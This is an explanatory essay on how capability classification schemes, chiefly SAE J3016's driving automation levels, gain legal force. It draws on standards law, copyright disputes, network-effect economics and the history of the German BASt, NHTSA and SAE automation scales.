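# Why some capability classifications become binding and their rivals do not

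## What a capability taxonomy is and how one becomes binding

A capability taxonomy is a published scheme that sorts systems into classes by what they can do, or by how much they do without a person. Engineers, regulators and companies have written such schemes for cars, trains, aircraft, ships and, more recently, AI models. The classes are usually ranked and have names such as level, grade or tier. Probably the best known is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. Most people call it by its document number, J3016. Its scale runs from level 0, no driving automation, to level 5, full driving automation.

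Several classification schemes often exist for the same technology. Over time, one may supply the terms that everybody uses. One may also come to determine who needs a permit, who must carry insurance or who pays after an accident. A scheme does not gain this second role just because everybody uses its terms.

### What a scheme can sort by

Two classifications with five or six levels can look alike but measure different things. For example, a car feature might steer, brake and accelerate on the motorway while the driver looks elsewhere, but may prompt the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. A capability scheme, in the narrow sense, would class this feature by how well it performs, such as whether it copes with heavy rain, merging lorries or 130 km/h. An autonomy scheme would class it by what it leaves for the person to do. A risk scheme would class it by how much harm a failure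 could cause, which on a motorway is a great deal.

Rankings by autonomy, capability and danger can easily differ. A shuttle that circles a campus at walking pace with nobody at the controls is highly autonomous but not very capable or dangerous. A lane-keeping system that works in all weather at full speed, but only under constant supervision, is less autonomous than the shuttle, more capable and potentially far more dangerous.

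J3016, SAE International's autonomy scheme, defines its levels by the roles of the human user, the automation and the rest of the vehicle in driving and in the fallback, which means bringing the car to safety when something goes wrong. A role is the part that the design assigns to an actor, whether or not the actor plays it, so a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver. The level belongs to the feature in use, so one car can move between levels during a trip. The motorway feature is at level 3, where the plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions* describes the driver's position as "You're not driving, but you will need to drive if prompted".

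An excellent level 3 feature and a poor one therefore have the same level. A legislator who requires a permit for level 3 is regulating a division of labour and hoping that it corresponds to risk. Because the level depends on what the designers intended, the maker usually assigns it, a practice known as self-classification.

### From common vocabulary to legal force

A scheme is binding when a person or firm gains or loses a duty, a permission or a liability by falling into one of its classes. Wide use is neither necessary nor sufficient. In September 2016 the US Department of Transportation told carmakers to classify their systems by SAE's definitions, and Mobility Engineering Technology's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reported this as the end of a contest over which scale was the industry's reference. But the document was policy guidance, so it did not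 make the scale binding. By contrast, the federal agency that ran Medicare adopted the American Medical Association's Current Procedural Terminology, a list of medical procedures and code numbers, into regulations and required its codes on claims. Doctors had to use the codes to be paid, whatever terms they preferred among themselves.

Private codes and standards are not law by themselves, as *Introduction to Voluntary Codes and Standards* (Coglianese, 2022) explains, but they can acquire legal effect in several ways. These can be ranked by how directly the class itself determines the legal result. The ranking is rough, since a lost lawsuit can cost a maker more than a breach of a minor regulation.

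Everyday vocabulary is the least binding. When a carmaker advertises the motorway feature as "level 3", *Driving Automation Definitions* treats that short description as the developer's promise to the public about the feature. A buyer misled by the label might have a claim under ordinary sales or advertising law, but that claim would rest on the advertisement. The label does not change the driver's duties under the traffic code.

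In official guidance, a public authority uses the taxonomy's terms without compelling anyone. Under the 2016 policy, makers chose their own level, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety agency, would advise them if it disagreed. NHTSA's later guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, listed 12 safety design elements for levels 3 to 5, including cybersecurity, consumer education and the system's behaviour after a crash. The maker of the motorway feature therefore had a checklist for its class of product but was free to ignore it, and the driver again had no new duty.

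A classification starts to become binding when a reporting duty depends on it. Connecticut General Assembly's *Pilot program to test fully autonomous vehicles* lets companies test such vehicles in up to four municipalities. Participating companies must give state officials the information the officials consider appropriate for measuring the programme, but may withhold commercially valuable or confidential material. The level is now a legal trigger, meaning a fact that brings a duty into force. The programme covers only levels 4 and 5, so the maker of the motorway feature has no duty to report under it. If the legislature had included level 3, the maker would have to report, but the driver would still have no duty to the state.

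A contract can bind more tightly, though only the people who sign it. Coglianese cites the General Services Administration's standards for federal buildings, which are hardly voluntary for a firm that wants to build one. Similarly, a rental company could order cars with a motorway feature "at SAE level 3". A maker that delivered a feature needing constant supervision would then be in breach, and the rental terms could require the customer to stay ready to take over. A large enough buyer could spread a classification scheme through an industry this way without legislation.

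The next route is through the courts, where a private standard can serve as evidence of reasonable care. American courts and legislatures differ on how much weight to give it. In *M & R Investment Co. v. Anzalotti*, the Nevada Supreme Court upheld an instruction that jurors must presume negligence if an elevator violated an industry safety code and the violation caused the injury. In *McKinnon v. Skil Corp.*, a federal appeals court let a saw manufacturer use its compliance with an industry standard as some evidence of due care. In *Kim v. Toyota*, California's Supreme Court held that such standards may be admissible when a jury weighs a design's risks against its benefits. Kentucky and Indiana go further by statute, presuming that a product was not defective if it met the standards of its time, though the injured person can rebut that presumption. Pennsylvania's highest court upheld a trial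 judge's decision to exclude an engineering standard from a strict liability case, in which the manufacturer's care was not the issue.

These cases concern standards for building something safely. J3016 contains no such requirements, so a maker could hardly defend the motorway feature by proving that it really is level 3. The level would instead be relevant to what the maker expected of the driver. After a crash, an injured driver could cite the level to show that the design did not require her to watch the road. The maker could answer that the same level required her to respond to the prompt. A judge or jury would decide how much weight to give the level.

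A legislature removes much of that discretion when it copies definitions into a statute. Connecticut's law defines terms from the SAE document, including "automated driving system", which means hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. The motorway feature meets that definition but falls outside the pilot, because the pilot's duties apply to a "fully autonomous vehicle", which must be at level 4 or 5. Its maker therefore doesn't need the five million dollars of insurance or the specially trained operator that the statute requires of testers. The programme's ban on testing on limited-access highways, where the feature is meant to be used, doesn't apply either. The maker and driver remain subject to the state's other motor vehicle law.

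Incorporation by reference is at the top. A rule identifies an outside text without reprinting it, which makes that text part of binding law (Bremer 2022). California used it for its rules on putting autonomous vehicles into public use. In the version in force in early 2025, *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 228.02* (2018) defined an autonomous vehicle as one that meets J3016's definition of level 3, 4 or 5, and incorporated the document. The same car that falls outside Connecticut's programme is thus covered by California's rules once the maker sells it to the public. The maker has to satisfy those rules, but the driver's own duties on the road come from other provisions.

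Even incorporating a standard into law does not by itself create a duty. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. observed in 2018 that some incorporated standards define people's legal obligations and others serve only as references. A taxonomy is nearly all definitions, so it takes effect when another provision of the law attaches a consequence to one of its classes.

### Which edition is the law

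Private bodies revise their documents, so the effect of a reference depends on which edition it covers. A fixed-edition reference makes one dated text binding, while a current-edition reference, which lawyers call dynamic, makes the latest published version binding.

Federal regulations in the United States allow only fixed references, which cover the edition that the Director of the Federal Register approved and exclude later revisions, under the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 1. General Provisions § 1.51.1 Policy* (2025). States differ in which kind they use. Connecticut ties its levels to the September 2016 edition of J3016. California named the April 2021 edition and added "as may be revised", which reads as a reference to the current edition.

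SAE International first issued J3016 in January 2014 and revised it in 2016, 2018 and 2021. The 2016 edition has 30 pages and the 2021 edition has 41. In 2019 Connecticut's legislature amended its statute to define the test operator as someone physically inside the vehicle, rather than in the driver's seat, but kept its reference to the 2016 edition although a newer one existed. A 2021 bill would have abolished the pilot and dropped the levels, according to a Connecticut General Assembly (2021) analysis. The federal Alternative Fuels Data Center's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Task Force and Pilot Program* page still listed the pilot in 2026.

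Suppose the SAE committee moved the line between levels 2 and 3, so that the motorway feature dropped to level 2. Under California's wording, its maker could escape the deployment rules without any official deciding anything. In Connecticut, a similar shift between levels 3 and 4 would change nothing until the legislature acted. Fixed references keep the decision with public officials, but the law becomes outdated. When a federal appeals court considered ten building-material standards in 2026, their publisher had updated nine of them since they were incorporated into the building code that Philadelphia had adopted. Current-edition references keep the law up to date but let a private committee change people's legal duties, and some jurisdictions forbid them for that reason. ACUS (2011), a report for the federal agency that studies administrative procedure, devotes a section to such prohibitions.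 The question matters now for the driving levels because the joint version of the taxonomy, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is listed as due for revision.

### Why American agencies reach for private schemes

US federal policy favours privately written standards by default. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, had long set this policy in its Circular A-119 when Congress made it law in the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 (OMB 1998). Section 12(d) of the Act directs that agencies "shall use" technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies. The Act allows exceptions, but an agency that uses a government standard instead must explain why. NIST's *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus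 Standards* (2025) is the latest in a yearly series that collects these cases.

A private scheme qualifies only if it comes from a consensus body. Coglianese lists the circular's tests for such a body: interested parties can take part, no group dominates, members get due notice and can appeal, and decisions rest on general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity. A classification from a broad engineering committee can plausibly qualify, but one that a single company or a few researchers publish on their own can't, however good it is.

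This gives committee-made taxonomies an advantage over rivals that an agency would have to write and defend itself. The policy guides federal agencies, so Connecticut and California were free to choose as they liked. It also affects only which document an agency picks once it wants a standard, not whether the agency imposes a duty.

### Who may read a privately owned law

Standards bodies often fund their work by selling copies, which conflicts with the idea that people can read the law they live under. Strauss, in *Private Standards Organizations and Public Law*, notes that one has to buy the standard to learn which colours the federal workplace-safety agency requires on caution signs. Mendelson (2015) points out that access matters to the consumers and neighbours whom the rules protect as well as to the regulated firms. A driver hurt while using the motorway feature would need that access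 if her claim depended on what the incorporated text means by level 3.

American courts have disagreed since 1980 about whether a standard keeps its copyright once it becomes law. The Congressional Research Service's *Copyright in Standards Incorporated by Reference into Law* (2025) traces the split. In *Veeck* (2002), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that model building codes enter the public domain once towns adopt them as law. The Ninth Circuit had ruled the other way in 1997, in a case about the medical procedure codes. It accepted that, without copyright, standards bodies might stop producing such work, and it found no evidence that anyone had trouble obtaining the codes. Some judges have also worried that if adoption ended the copyright, the government might owe the owner compensation for taking its property.

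The Supreme Court came close to the question in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), when a non-profit group posted Georgia's official annotated code online. The Court ruled for the group because judges and legislators hold no copyright in what they write in their official roles. Access groups cite the ruling's principle that "no one can own the law". Standards bodies reply that the test depends on who wrote the text, and that they are not legislators. Lower courts that have since addressed the point have sided with the standards bodies on ownership, but have mostly let the copying continue as fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that non-commercial posting of incorporated standards is fair use. In 2026 the Third Circuit found that a for-profit site would probably succeed with the same defence in a building-materials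 case, which the U.S. Copyright Office summarises in *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026). That ruling was preliminary, and the judges said they lacked the information to measure the harm to the publisher's sales.

Congress has a compromise before it that seems to please few. The Pro Codes Act, back in the Senate in March 2026 according to IPWatchdog's *As ‘Pro Codes Act’ is Reintroduced, Opponents Warn of Threats* (2026), would let standards keep their copyright after incorporation if the owner makes them free to read online. The mechanical engineers' society, 

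## What theories of competing standards predict

Economists have studied contests between typewriter keyboards, railway gauges and video formats since the 1980s, and much of their reasoning applies to capability taxonomies. A scheme of levels is worth more to each user when other people use it too. An engineer who writes "level 3" in a specification, for example, needs a supplier who reads it the same way. Economists call this a network effect. It can explain why one vocabulary drives out the others, but not why a legislature attaches a permit or an insurance duty to one of the classes. Political scientists and lawyers have done the useful work on that question.

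### Expectations and tipping

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) sets out one of the basic models. Buyers choose a brand before they know how many others will choose it, so they rely on their expectations. A buyer gains r + v(y) − p, where r is the product's value to her apart from its network, v(y) is the value to her of a network of expected size y, and p is the price. Firms decide how much to sell, taking buyers' expectations as given, and the model keeps only outcomes in which those expectations prove correct.

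More than one outcome can fulfill buyers' expectations. If buyers expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it does dominate. Under other expectations, several firms share the market. Katz and Shapiro do not explain how people come to hold one expectation rather than another. For classification schemes, that is probably the most important question, because the price of a document matters far less than the harm of being misunderstood.

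When all products are compatible, the model has only one equilibrium, so expectations about the winner no longer affect the outcome. For that reason, firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, and firms with small networks tend to favour it. By analogy, the publisher of a leading taxonomy has little reason to publish a table converting its levels to a rival's, but the rival has a strong reason to do so.

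### A small model of two schemes

Suppose schemes A and B classify the same vehicles, and A fits every user's work one unit worse than B. Each user also gains five units multiplied by the share of other users on the same scheme. If people expect a share s to use A, then A gives each user 5s − 1 and B gives 5(1 − s), so A is the better choice when s is above 0.6.

| Expected share on A | Gain from A | Gain from B | Users choose |
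|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | 5 | B |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.5 | B |
| 60% | 2 | 2 | either |
| 62.5% | 2.125 | 1.875 | A |
| 100% | 4 | 0 | A |

Everyone picks A if they expect more than 60 per cent of users to pick it, and B if they expect fewer. Both results are stable, although users are one unit better off if they all pick B. In general, the tipping point exceeds one half by the gap in fit divided by twice the strength of the network effect. The worse a scheme fits relative to its rival, the larger the majority users must expect it to attract before they pick it. If the gap here exceeded five units, nobody would pick A, whatever they expected others to do.

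Suppose people expect an even split between A and B, so everyone is about to choose B. A regulator then announces that its next guidance document will use A's terms. The announcement imposes no duty and does not change the gains in the table. But if users expect a quarter of the people who were going to use B to switch, the expected share on A rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent, and A becomes the better choice even for users who think the regulator picked the wrong scheme. A has become a focal point, the option people choose because they expect others to choose it. If users expect only one in ten to switch, the share reaches 55 per cent and they still choose B. An announcement may well fail in this way if few firms watch the agency or if the agency has reversed itself before.

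A legal duty changes the gains. If the law reduces the gain from using B by f units, perhaps through a refused permit, the tipping point falls to (6 − f)/10. A penalty of two units lowers it to 40 per cent, and a penalty above six makes A the better choice even for someone who expects nobody else to use it. Everybody ends up using A after either an announcement or a penalty, so an observer can't tell from usage figures whether a scheme is binding and has to check the legal text.

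The model leaves out ways of using two schemes side by side. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes four routes to compatibility: separate choices by individual users, negotiation in a standards body, following a leader, and using converters or several systems at once. A table that translates A's levels into B's is a converter. If it recovers half the benefit that users lose by being on different schemes, the tipping point rises to 70 per cent. If it recovers four-fifths, A can never do better than B, because the outcome then depends only on fit. Good conversion tables should therefore weaken the pull towards a single vocabulary and help the scheme that fits best.

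The model also assumes that everyone chooses at once, whereas real users arrive with habits. If everyone is on B, the first firm to move to A goes from a gain of five to a loss of one. In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) showed that this unequal burden on early movers can hold back a worthwhile change, which they call excess inertia. A market may also switch too readily, because a successful new standard leaves users of the old one stranded. They also analyze product preannouncements, in which a firm tells buyers about a product before it is on sale. The regulator's announcement in the model is a public version of a preannouncement.

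### Whether an early lead lasts

David (1985) argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that an early and partly accidental lead can settle a contest between standards for good, a process economists call path-dependent. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States, and rival keyboards were appearing. The inventors of touch typing then designed it for the QWERTY layout of the Remington machine. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY. Makers could change a keyboard cheaply but typists could not easily relearn one, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

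David traced this lock-in to three conditions: parts of a system that have to match, costs that fall as more people use it, and investments that are hard to reverse. Taxonomies partly meet these conditions. Engineers learn the levels, suppliers' contracts use them, and test reports that use different levels are hard to compare. But a definition can be changed without relaying track, so users are presumably less locked in to a taxonomy than to a railway gauge.

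The economist W. Brian Arthur put the idea in numerical form, and Puffert reproduces his example in *Path Dependence*. Adopters arrive one at a time. Some prefer technique A by two units and others prefer B by two, and every ten earlier adopters add one unit to a technique's value. Once one technique leads by more than twenty adopters, even people who preferred the other choose it. Which technique gets that lead depends on the chance order in which people arrive. In another version, A is worth 10 to its first adopter and B is worth 4. Each would be worth 13 after thirty adoptions, and after ninety B would be worth 31 and A 19. Yet every newcomer chooses A because it is ahead, so B is never adopted.

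Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that this requires people to be oddly passive. If adopters know how the gains will grow, they can foresee that B will bring larger gains. If somebody owns B, the owner can subsidise early adopters and recover the money later. They accept that the past often limits present choices, and that some choices look bad in hindsight. But they doubt that markets often stay with a choice that people know to be worse and could profitably change. Their objection has less force for law, since the owner of a better taxonomy can't win over a legislature by cutting its price.

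The argument over keyboards was partly about how good the alternative was. David relied on US Navy experiments with August Dvorak's layout, in which the gains supposedly repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. The Library of Congress (2023) gives the reported increase in production as about 74 per cent, but adds that a federal agency tried the layout in 1956 and kept QWERTY. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) attacked the Navy evidence and, according to Puffert, cited ergonomic studies that put the advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. Puffert adds an estimate of about 10 per cent from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman. Puffert thinks the critics were right that switching would not pay, but notes that they never answered David's account of how typing lessons helped QWERTY win. *Separating Myth from Probability* (Kay, 2011) tested several stories about the keyboard's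 origins with probability theory and electronic searches, and found strong support for David.

An early standard can lose to a later rival that has a feature buyers want. Sony's Betamax video recorder went on sale in April 1975, and recorders using the rival VHS format reached American shops in the summer of 1977. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax, and Liebowitz and Margolis attribute this to VHS's longer recording time. Expectations also played a part, since Puffert reports evidence that manufacturers and distributors backed VHS because they saw others doing so.

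Railway gauges are better evidence that an early lead helps a standard win. The standard gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches comes from a coal tramway near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson had worked. Over half of the world's railway routes now use it, although most engineers would have preferred something wider. In a worldwide history of gauges, Puffert found that wherever a region replaced a mixture of gauges with a single standard, it was one of the earliest gauges. His evidence covers many lines and countries but only one technology, in which a mismatch physically stops the train.

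Law can also prolong an old arrangement. British railways hauled small, outdated coal wagons until the mid-twentieth century. Puffert cites estimates by the historian Peter Scott that larger, railway-owned wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and given society a return of about 24 per cent. But regulation obliged the railways to haul the collieries' old wagons at set rates or compensate the owners, so the railways would not have profited from the change. The change came only after the state nationalised the railways and the collieries. Connecticut's continued use of an old edition of SAE's levels is a much milder example.

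Classifications also persist because people build other things on top of them. Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star made the best-known argument of this kind in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), whose cases include the international classification of diseases and South Africa's racial categories under apartheid. Once a classification is part of forms, databases and routines, people stop noticing it, though it still limits what they can record. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, similarly compared the codes that an organisation needs to function with long-lasting capital equipment. For example, an accident form with boxes for levels 0 to 5 would make a police officer pick a number even if none described the car well. Analysts would then count crashes by level, and a legislator who wanted to rely on those counts would have a reason to write the levels into law.

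### Who gets to write the standard

The economic models mostly take the competing options as given. In *Standards for global markets*, Büthe and Mattli (2010) ask how a particular specification becomes the international standard. They focus on two private bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which together produce about 80 per cent of international product standards. Laws often build on these standards, partly because a World Trade Organization agreement requires member states to base technical regulations on international standards whenever possible.

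A national delegation has the most influence in these bodies if it hears of a project early and presents a single position. Committees settle the scope of a standard in the first stages and normally can't reopen it later. Most European countries have a single national standards body, organised much like ISO itself, which passes on information and works out a common position. The United States has several hundred competing bodies that share information mainly with their own members. Büthe and Mattli call the degree of fit between domestic and international bodies institutional complementarity.

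To test the idea, they surveyed standards managers and experts in five industries in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain in 2001 and 2002. They received 1,385 responses, a response rate of 32 per cent. In American firms, 87 per cent of respondents expected standard-setting to keep moving to the international level, as did 95 per cent in European firms. But only 52 per cent of the Americans thought that international bodies should come first, against 93 per cent of the Europeans. American firms also reported more often that the first draft of a new international standard differed from what they already did. In both regions, most respondents said that getting involved early was important to their influence.

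Economic power does not explain this gap well, since the United States and Europe are about equally strong. In *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), which summarises a larger project with more than 2,000 firms and over 200 interviews, Büthe and Mattli report that in accounting standards, American institutions are the better fit and American interests tend to prevail. Overall economic strength cannot easily explain why the same country does well in one field and badly in another.

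The survey is still limited evidence on this question. It records what firms said about their own influence, and two-thirds of those approached did not reply. It also covers products such as steel and medical devices, where firms argue over the content of one standard rather than over which of several classification schemes should prevail. SAE's driving levels are a slightly awkward case for the theory because an American society wrote them before ISO joined in publishing them.

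### What a court can use

Lawyers also use "standard" to mean a broad legal test, such as reasonable care, as opposed to a rule, such as a speed limit. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court gives a standard its content afterwards. Rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so a rule is usually worth writing when the same situation comes up often. But a rule covers some harmless conduct and misses some dangerous conduct. For example, a permit requirement that begins at level 3 would cover the slow campus shuttle and miss the fast lane-keeping system.

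*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) separates how detailed a law is from whether its content is set before or after the event. A legislature can fix two classes in advance or twenty, and a court can draw crude or fine distinctions afterward. A taxonomy is therefore more rule-like if a maker can tell which class a product belongs to before selling it and a judge would later reach the same answer, regardless of how many levels the taxonomy has.

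Capability taxonomies vary considerably on this test. A vehicle's weight is easy to determine, because anyone with a weighbridge gets the same figure. An SAE level is harder, since a court might have to reconstruct the designers' intentions from manuals, design documents and advertisements. A class defined as "drives as well as a careful human" would hardly be a rule, because nobody could be sure what it covered until a court had decided a case about a crash.

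### Five explanations

These theories suggest five reasons why one scheme wins.

The first factor is an early start. If David and Arthur are right, we would expect the scheme that gains users first to prevail even when a later one fits better, and legislators to copy whatever words are already in use.

Another explanation is legal authority. Every binding scheme has some authority behind it, so this explains something only if official backing comes before wide use, as with the announcement in the model, or if an authority's own scheme beats an outsider's. The US Transportation Department's endorsement of SAE's levels in 2016 may be an example of backing that came first, depending on how widely the industry already used the levels.

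Büthe and Mattli's work implies that a scheme may win because its authors have the best access to rule-makers. The American federal preference for standards from consensus bodies would strengthen this effect. Access of this kind should leave evidence, such as authors on advisory panels or committee wording that reappears in a draft rule.

The fourth explanation is that lawmakers choose the scheme that fits the law's purpose. A liability statute depends on who was driving, and an insurance rule depends on how much damage is likely. A scheme that sorts by something else will apply the law to the wrong people, however popular it is. Two laws about the same vehicle might therefore use different schemes, or a law might take one definition from a taxonomy and leave the rest.

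Finally, the scheme that is easiest to verify may win, as Kaplow's analysis of the costs of application suggests. Lawmakers should prefer classes that an official can check from a document, a measurement or a look at the driver's seat. Where a law does use a class that is hard to check, it should require makers to classify their own products.

| Explanation | What should appear if it is right | What would count against it |
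|---|---|---|
| Early start | The earliest scheme with real uptake becomes common, and laws copy it | A later scheme displaces one that already has many users |
| Legal authority | Wide use follows official backing, and official schemes beat private ones | An authority drops its own scheme for one already in wide use |
| Access to rule-makers | The authors advise the rule-makers early, and their wording reappears in the law | Lawmakers adopt a scheme whose authors had no contact with them |
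| Fit to the legal question | Laws that ask different questions use different schemes or parts of schemes | One scheme triggers unrelated duties that its classes do not match |
| Cheap verification | Legal triggers are easy to check, or the maker certifies the class | Laws rely on classes that need costly expert judgement, although simpler facts would do |

An early start and access to rule-makers could affect either a classification's use as common vocabulary or its legal force. How well it fits the legal question and how easily it can be verified affect almost only its legal force, since engineers can share a vocabulary that no court could apply. Legal authority affects common vocabulary through expectations and legal force through penalties.

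We can't tell from theory how much weight each explanation deserves. David warned that the keyboard story alone did not show how much of the world works that way, and the quantitative evidence has a similar gap. Büthe and Mattli sampled firms, Puffert followed one technology, and the keyboard studies measured typing speed. A proper estimate would need a large sample of contests, including the losing schemes, but transport provides only a handful of contests and many losing schemes leave few records.

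The explanations also overlap. SAE's levels had federal backing from 2016 and came from a broad committee, so both legal authority and access to rule-makers could help explain their success in the United States. Cases where the explanations predict different winners are the most informative, such as when an agency had its own scheme but an outside body's was gaining users, or when engineers all used one scale but the legislature chose a simpler factual test. The order of events matters a lot in these cases, because officials can't have made a scheme popular if they adopted it after everyone else.

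## Road vehicles: how the SAE levels replaced the NHTSA levels

Between 2012 and 2014 a German federal research institute, the American vehicle-safety agency NHTSA and SAE International each published a scale of driving automation. SAE's came last, but in September 2016 NHTSA dropped its own levels and told carmakers to classify their systems by SAE's. Most of the steps in between have dates, so we can check theories of competing standards against them.

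### Three scales in seventeen months

Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) asked a project group how German law would treat cars that do some or all of the driving, including who would be liable after a crash. The study needed categories of automation, and *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation* (Gasser, Arzt and colleagues) based its categories on the tasks that each kind of system leaves to the driver. The table of categories is dated 6 September 2010. BASt's German report, *Rechtsfolgen zunehmender Fahrzeugautomatisierung*, came out online in August 2012, and its English translation followed in December 2013.

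In the category "driver only", the driver steers, brakes and accelerates for the whole trip. An "assisted" driver hands over either steering or speed, as with adaptive cruise control, and does the rest. With "partial automation", the system handles both for a time, but the driver has to watch it constantly and be ready to take over at any moment. With "high automation", the driver doesn't have to watch constantly. The system detects its own limits and prompts the driver in good time, but it can't always bring the car to safety if the driver doesn't respond. A system with "full automation" can, as in the group's example of a "motorway pilot" that brakes to a standstill when nobody answers the prompt.

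Even this "full" automation had limits, since the motorway pilot works only on motorways and only up to a certain speed. Gasser and colleagues had no category for a car that could drive itself anywhere and did not expect to see one on public roads soon.

NHTSA set out its levels in May 2013, in its *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*. Several states were opening their roads to tests of self-driving cars, and the states and the companies had asked the agency how to run such tests safely. The agency also thought people were mixing up self-driving cars, crash-avoidance systems and communication between vehicles, and it wanted a clearer way to discuss them.

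At NHTSA's level 0 the driver alone controls the brakes, steering and throttle, though the car may give warnings. At level 1 the car automates one or more functions that operate independently, such as cruise control or automatic braking. At level 2 at least two main controls work together, so the driver can have her hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals at the same time, but she must still watch the road and may have to take over without warning. At level 3 she can hand over all safety-critical functions under certain conditions and need not watch constantly, but she must be available to take over occasionally, with a comfortable amount of time to do so. At level 4 the car drives and watches the road for an entire trip, with or without anybody inside.

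SAE International issued the first edition of J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving*, on 16 January 2014. The twelve-page information report had six levels but gave detailed definitions only for the top three. A short summary, SAE International's *Automated Driving*, sorted all six by who steers and controls the speed, who monitors the driving environment, who is the fallback, and in which driving modes the system works. A driving mode is a type of driving, such as merging onto an expressway or driving slowly in a traffic jam.

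At SAE's level 0, "no automation", the human does all the driving, even if the car gives warnings or briefly intervenes. At level 1, "driver assistance", the system handles either steering or speed, and at level 2, "partial automation", it handles both while the human monitors the road. From level 3 upwards, the system monitors the road. At level 3, "conditional automation", a human is the fallback and must respond to the system's requests to intervene. At level 4, "high automation", the system needs no human fallback but works only in some driving modes. At level 5, "full automation", it can drive in any conditions a human driver could manage.

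### Where the scales part

| Division of labour | BASt | NHTSA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver does everything | Driver only | 0 | 0 |
| System steers or controls speed; driver does the rest and monitors the road | Assisted | 1 | 1 |
| System does both; driver monitors the road | Partial automation | 2 | 2 |
| System drives and monitors; driver is the fallback | High automation | 3 | 3 |
| System drives, monitors and is its own fallback, within limits | Full automation | 3, or 4 if it covers an entire trip | 4 |
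| The same, wherever a human could drive | No category | 4 | 5 |

The three scales share the most important dividing line for drivers, between a system that a person has to watch and one that monitors the road itself. Above that line, BASt and SAE use some of the same names for different things. "High automation" is level 3 in the German scheme and level 4 in SAE's, and BASt's "full automation" is roughly SAE's level 4. An engineer who translated the German terms word for word would overstate what the car can do.

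BASt and SAE also separate systems that need a person as the fallback from systems that don't, a distinction NHTSA did not make below its top level. The motorway pilot does not cover an entire trip, so it would be at level 3 on NHTSA's scale, together with a feature that cannot reliably make the car safe if the driver has fallen asleep.

NHTSA's 2013 scale gave its top level, level 4, to any car that could complete a trip by itself, regardless of where it could do so. That level would include both a shuttle that never leaves its campus and a car that could cross the continent in a snowstorm, which SAE puts at levels 4 and 5 respectively. Božović's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (2026), published by the technology site Engadget in August 2026, discusses what separates Waymo's robotaxis from SAE level 5. That question would not arise on NHTSA's scale, because the robotaxis would already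 be at the top level.

The lower levels differ too. NHTSA counted electronic stability control, which corrects a skid, as level 1. It had required the technology on all new light vehicles from model year 2011, so every new American car was at least level 1. SAE left out systems that intervene only for a moment, because they don't change the driver's role, so it would put a car with nothing more advanced at level 0.

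### Who wrote J3016 and who backed it

*SAE Levels of Driving Automation*, a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society by Bryant Walker Smith, who served on the SAE committee, describes its members as "experts from industry and government" but does not list them. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee by 2021, named one contributor in SAE International's interview *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Andy Christensen of the carmaker Nissan, who drew the graphics. She also said that Americans had been the primary authors. SAE committee members act as individuals and don't formally speak for their employers, but regulators clearly had some way to follow the work.

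Carmakers' associations backed the SAE levels almost at once. *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety* (Tellis, Engelman and colleagues, 2016) lists three endorsements: the German association, VDA, in a document of 24 December 2013; the international association, OICA, in a March 2014 paper for the United Nations forum on vehicle regulations; and the European association, ACEA, in July 2014.

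The German endorsement is dated three weeks before SAE issued J3016. Members of the association may have seen a draft or read Smith, who published the table of levels before the report came out. Robohub's *SAE defines six levels of driving automation* (2014), a repost of his piece, dates the original to 18 December.

Endorsement by an association is weaker evidence than use by its members. A count of specifications or supply contracts that used SAE's levels in 2014 and 2015 would be better, but there doesn't seem to be one. Many German experts were still using BASt's categories, but the industry had chosen SAE's. Tellis and colleagues report that by March 2016 VDA was working with BASt to align BASt's categories with J3016 and add a sixth level for driving without limits.

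SAE also made its levels easy to share. It sold the full 2014 report, but anyone could copy the summary table for free if they credited SAE and left the table unchanged. The 2016 edition was free to download.

### Six carmakers compare the scales

Tellis and colleagues wrote their report for the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership (CAMP), a research body run by carmakers. Ford led the project, and General Motors, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Toyota and Volkswagen's American group took part. NHTSA paid for the project under a cooperative agreement, and the agency's Frank Barickman advised the authors.

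The BASt, NHTSA and SAE scales were compared on five criteria. A good scale should make the roles of driver and system unambiguous, give every system exactly one level, and let engineers derive requirements and tests while a design is still a proposal. It should also be simple enough for drivers to understand and independent of the technology inside the car. In this comparison, SAE's levels "appeared to offer the greatest alignment" with the criteria.

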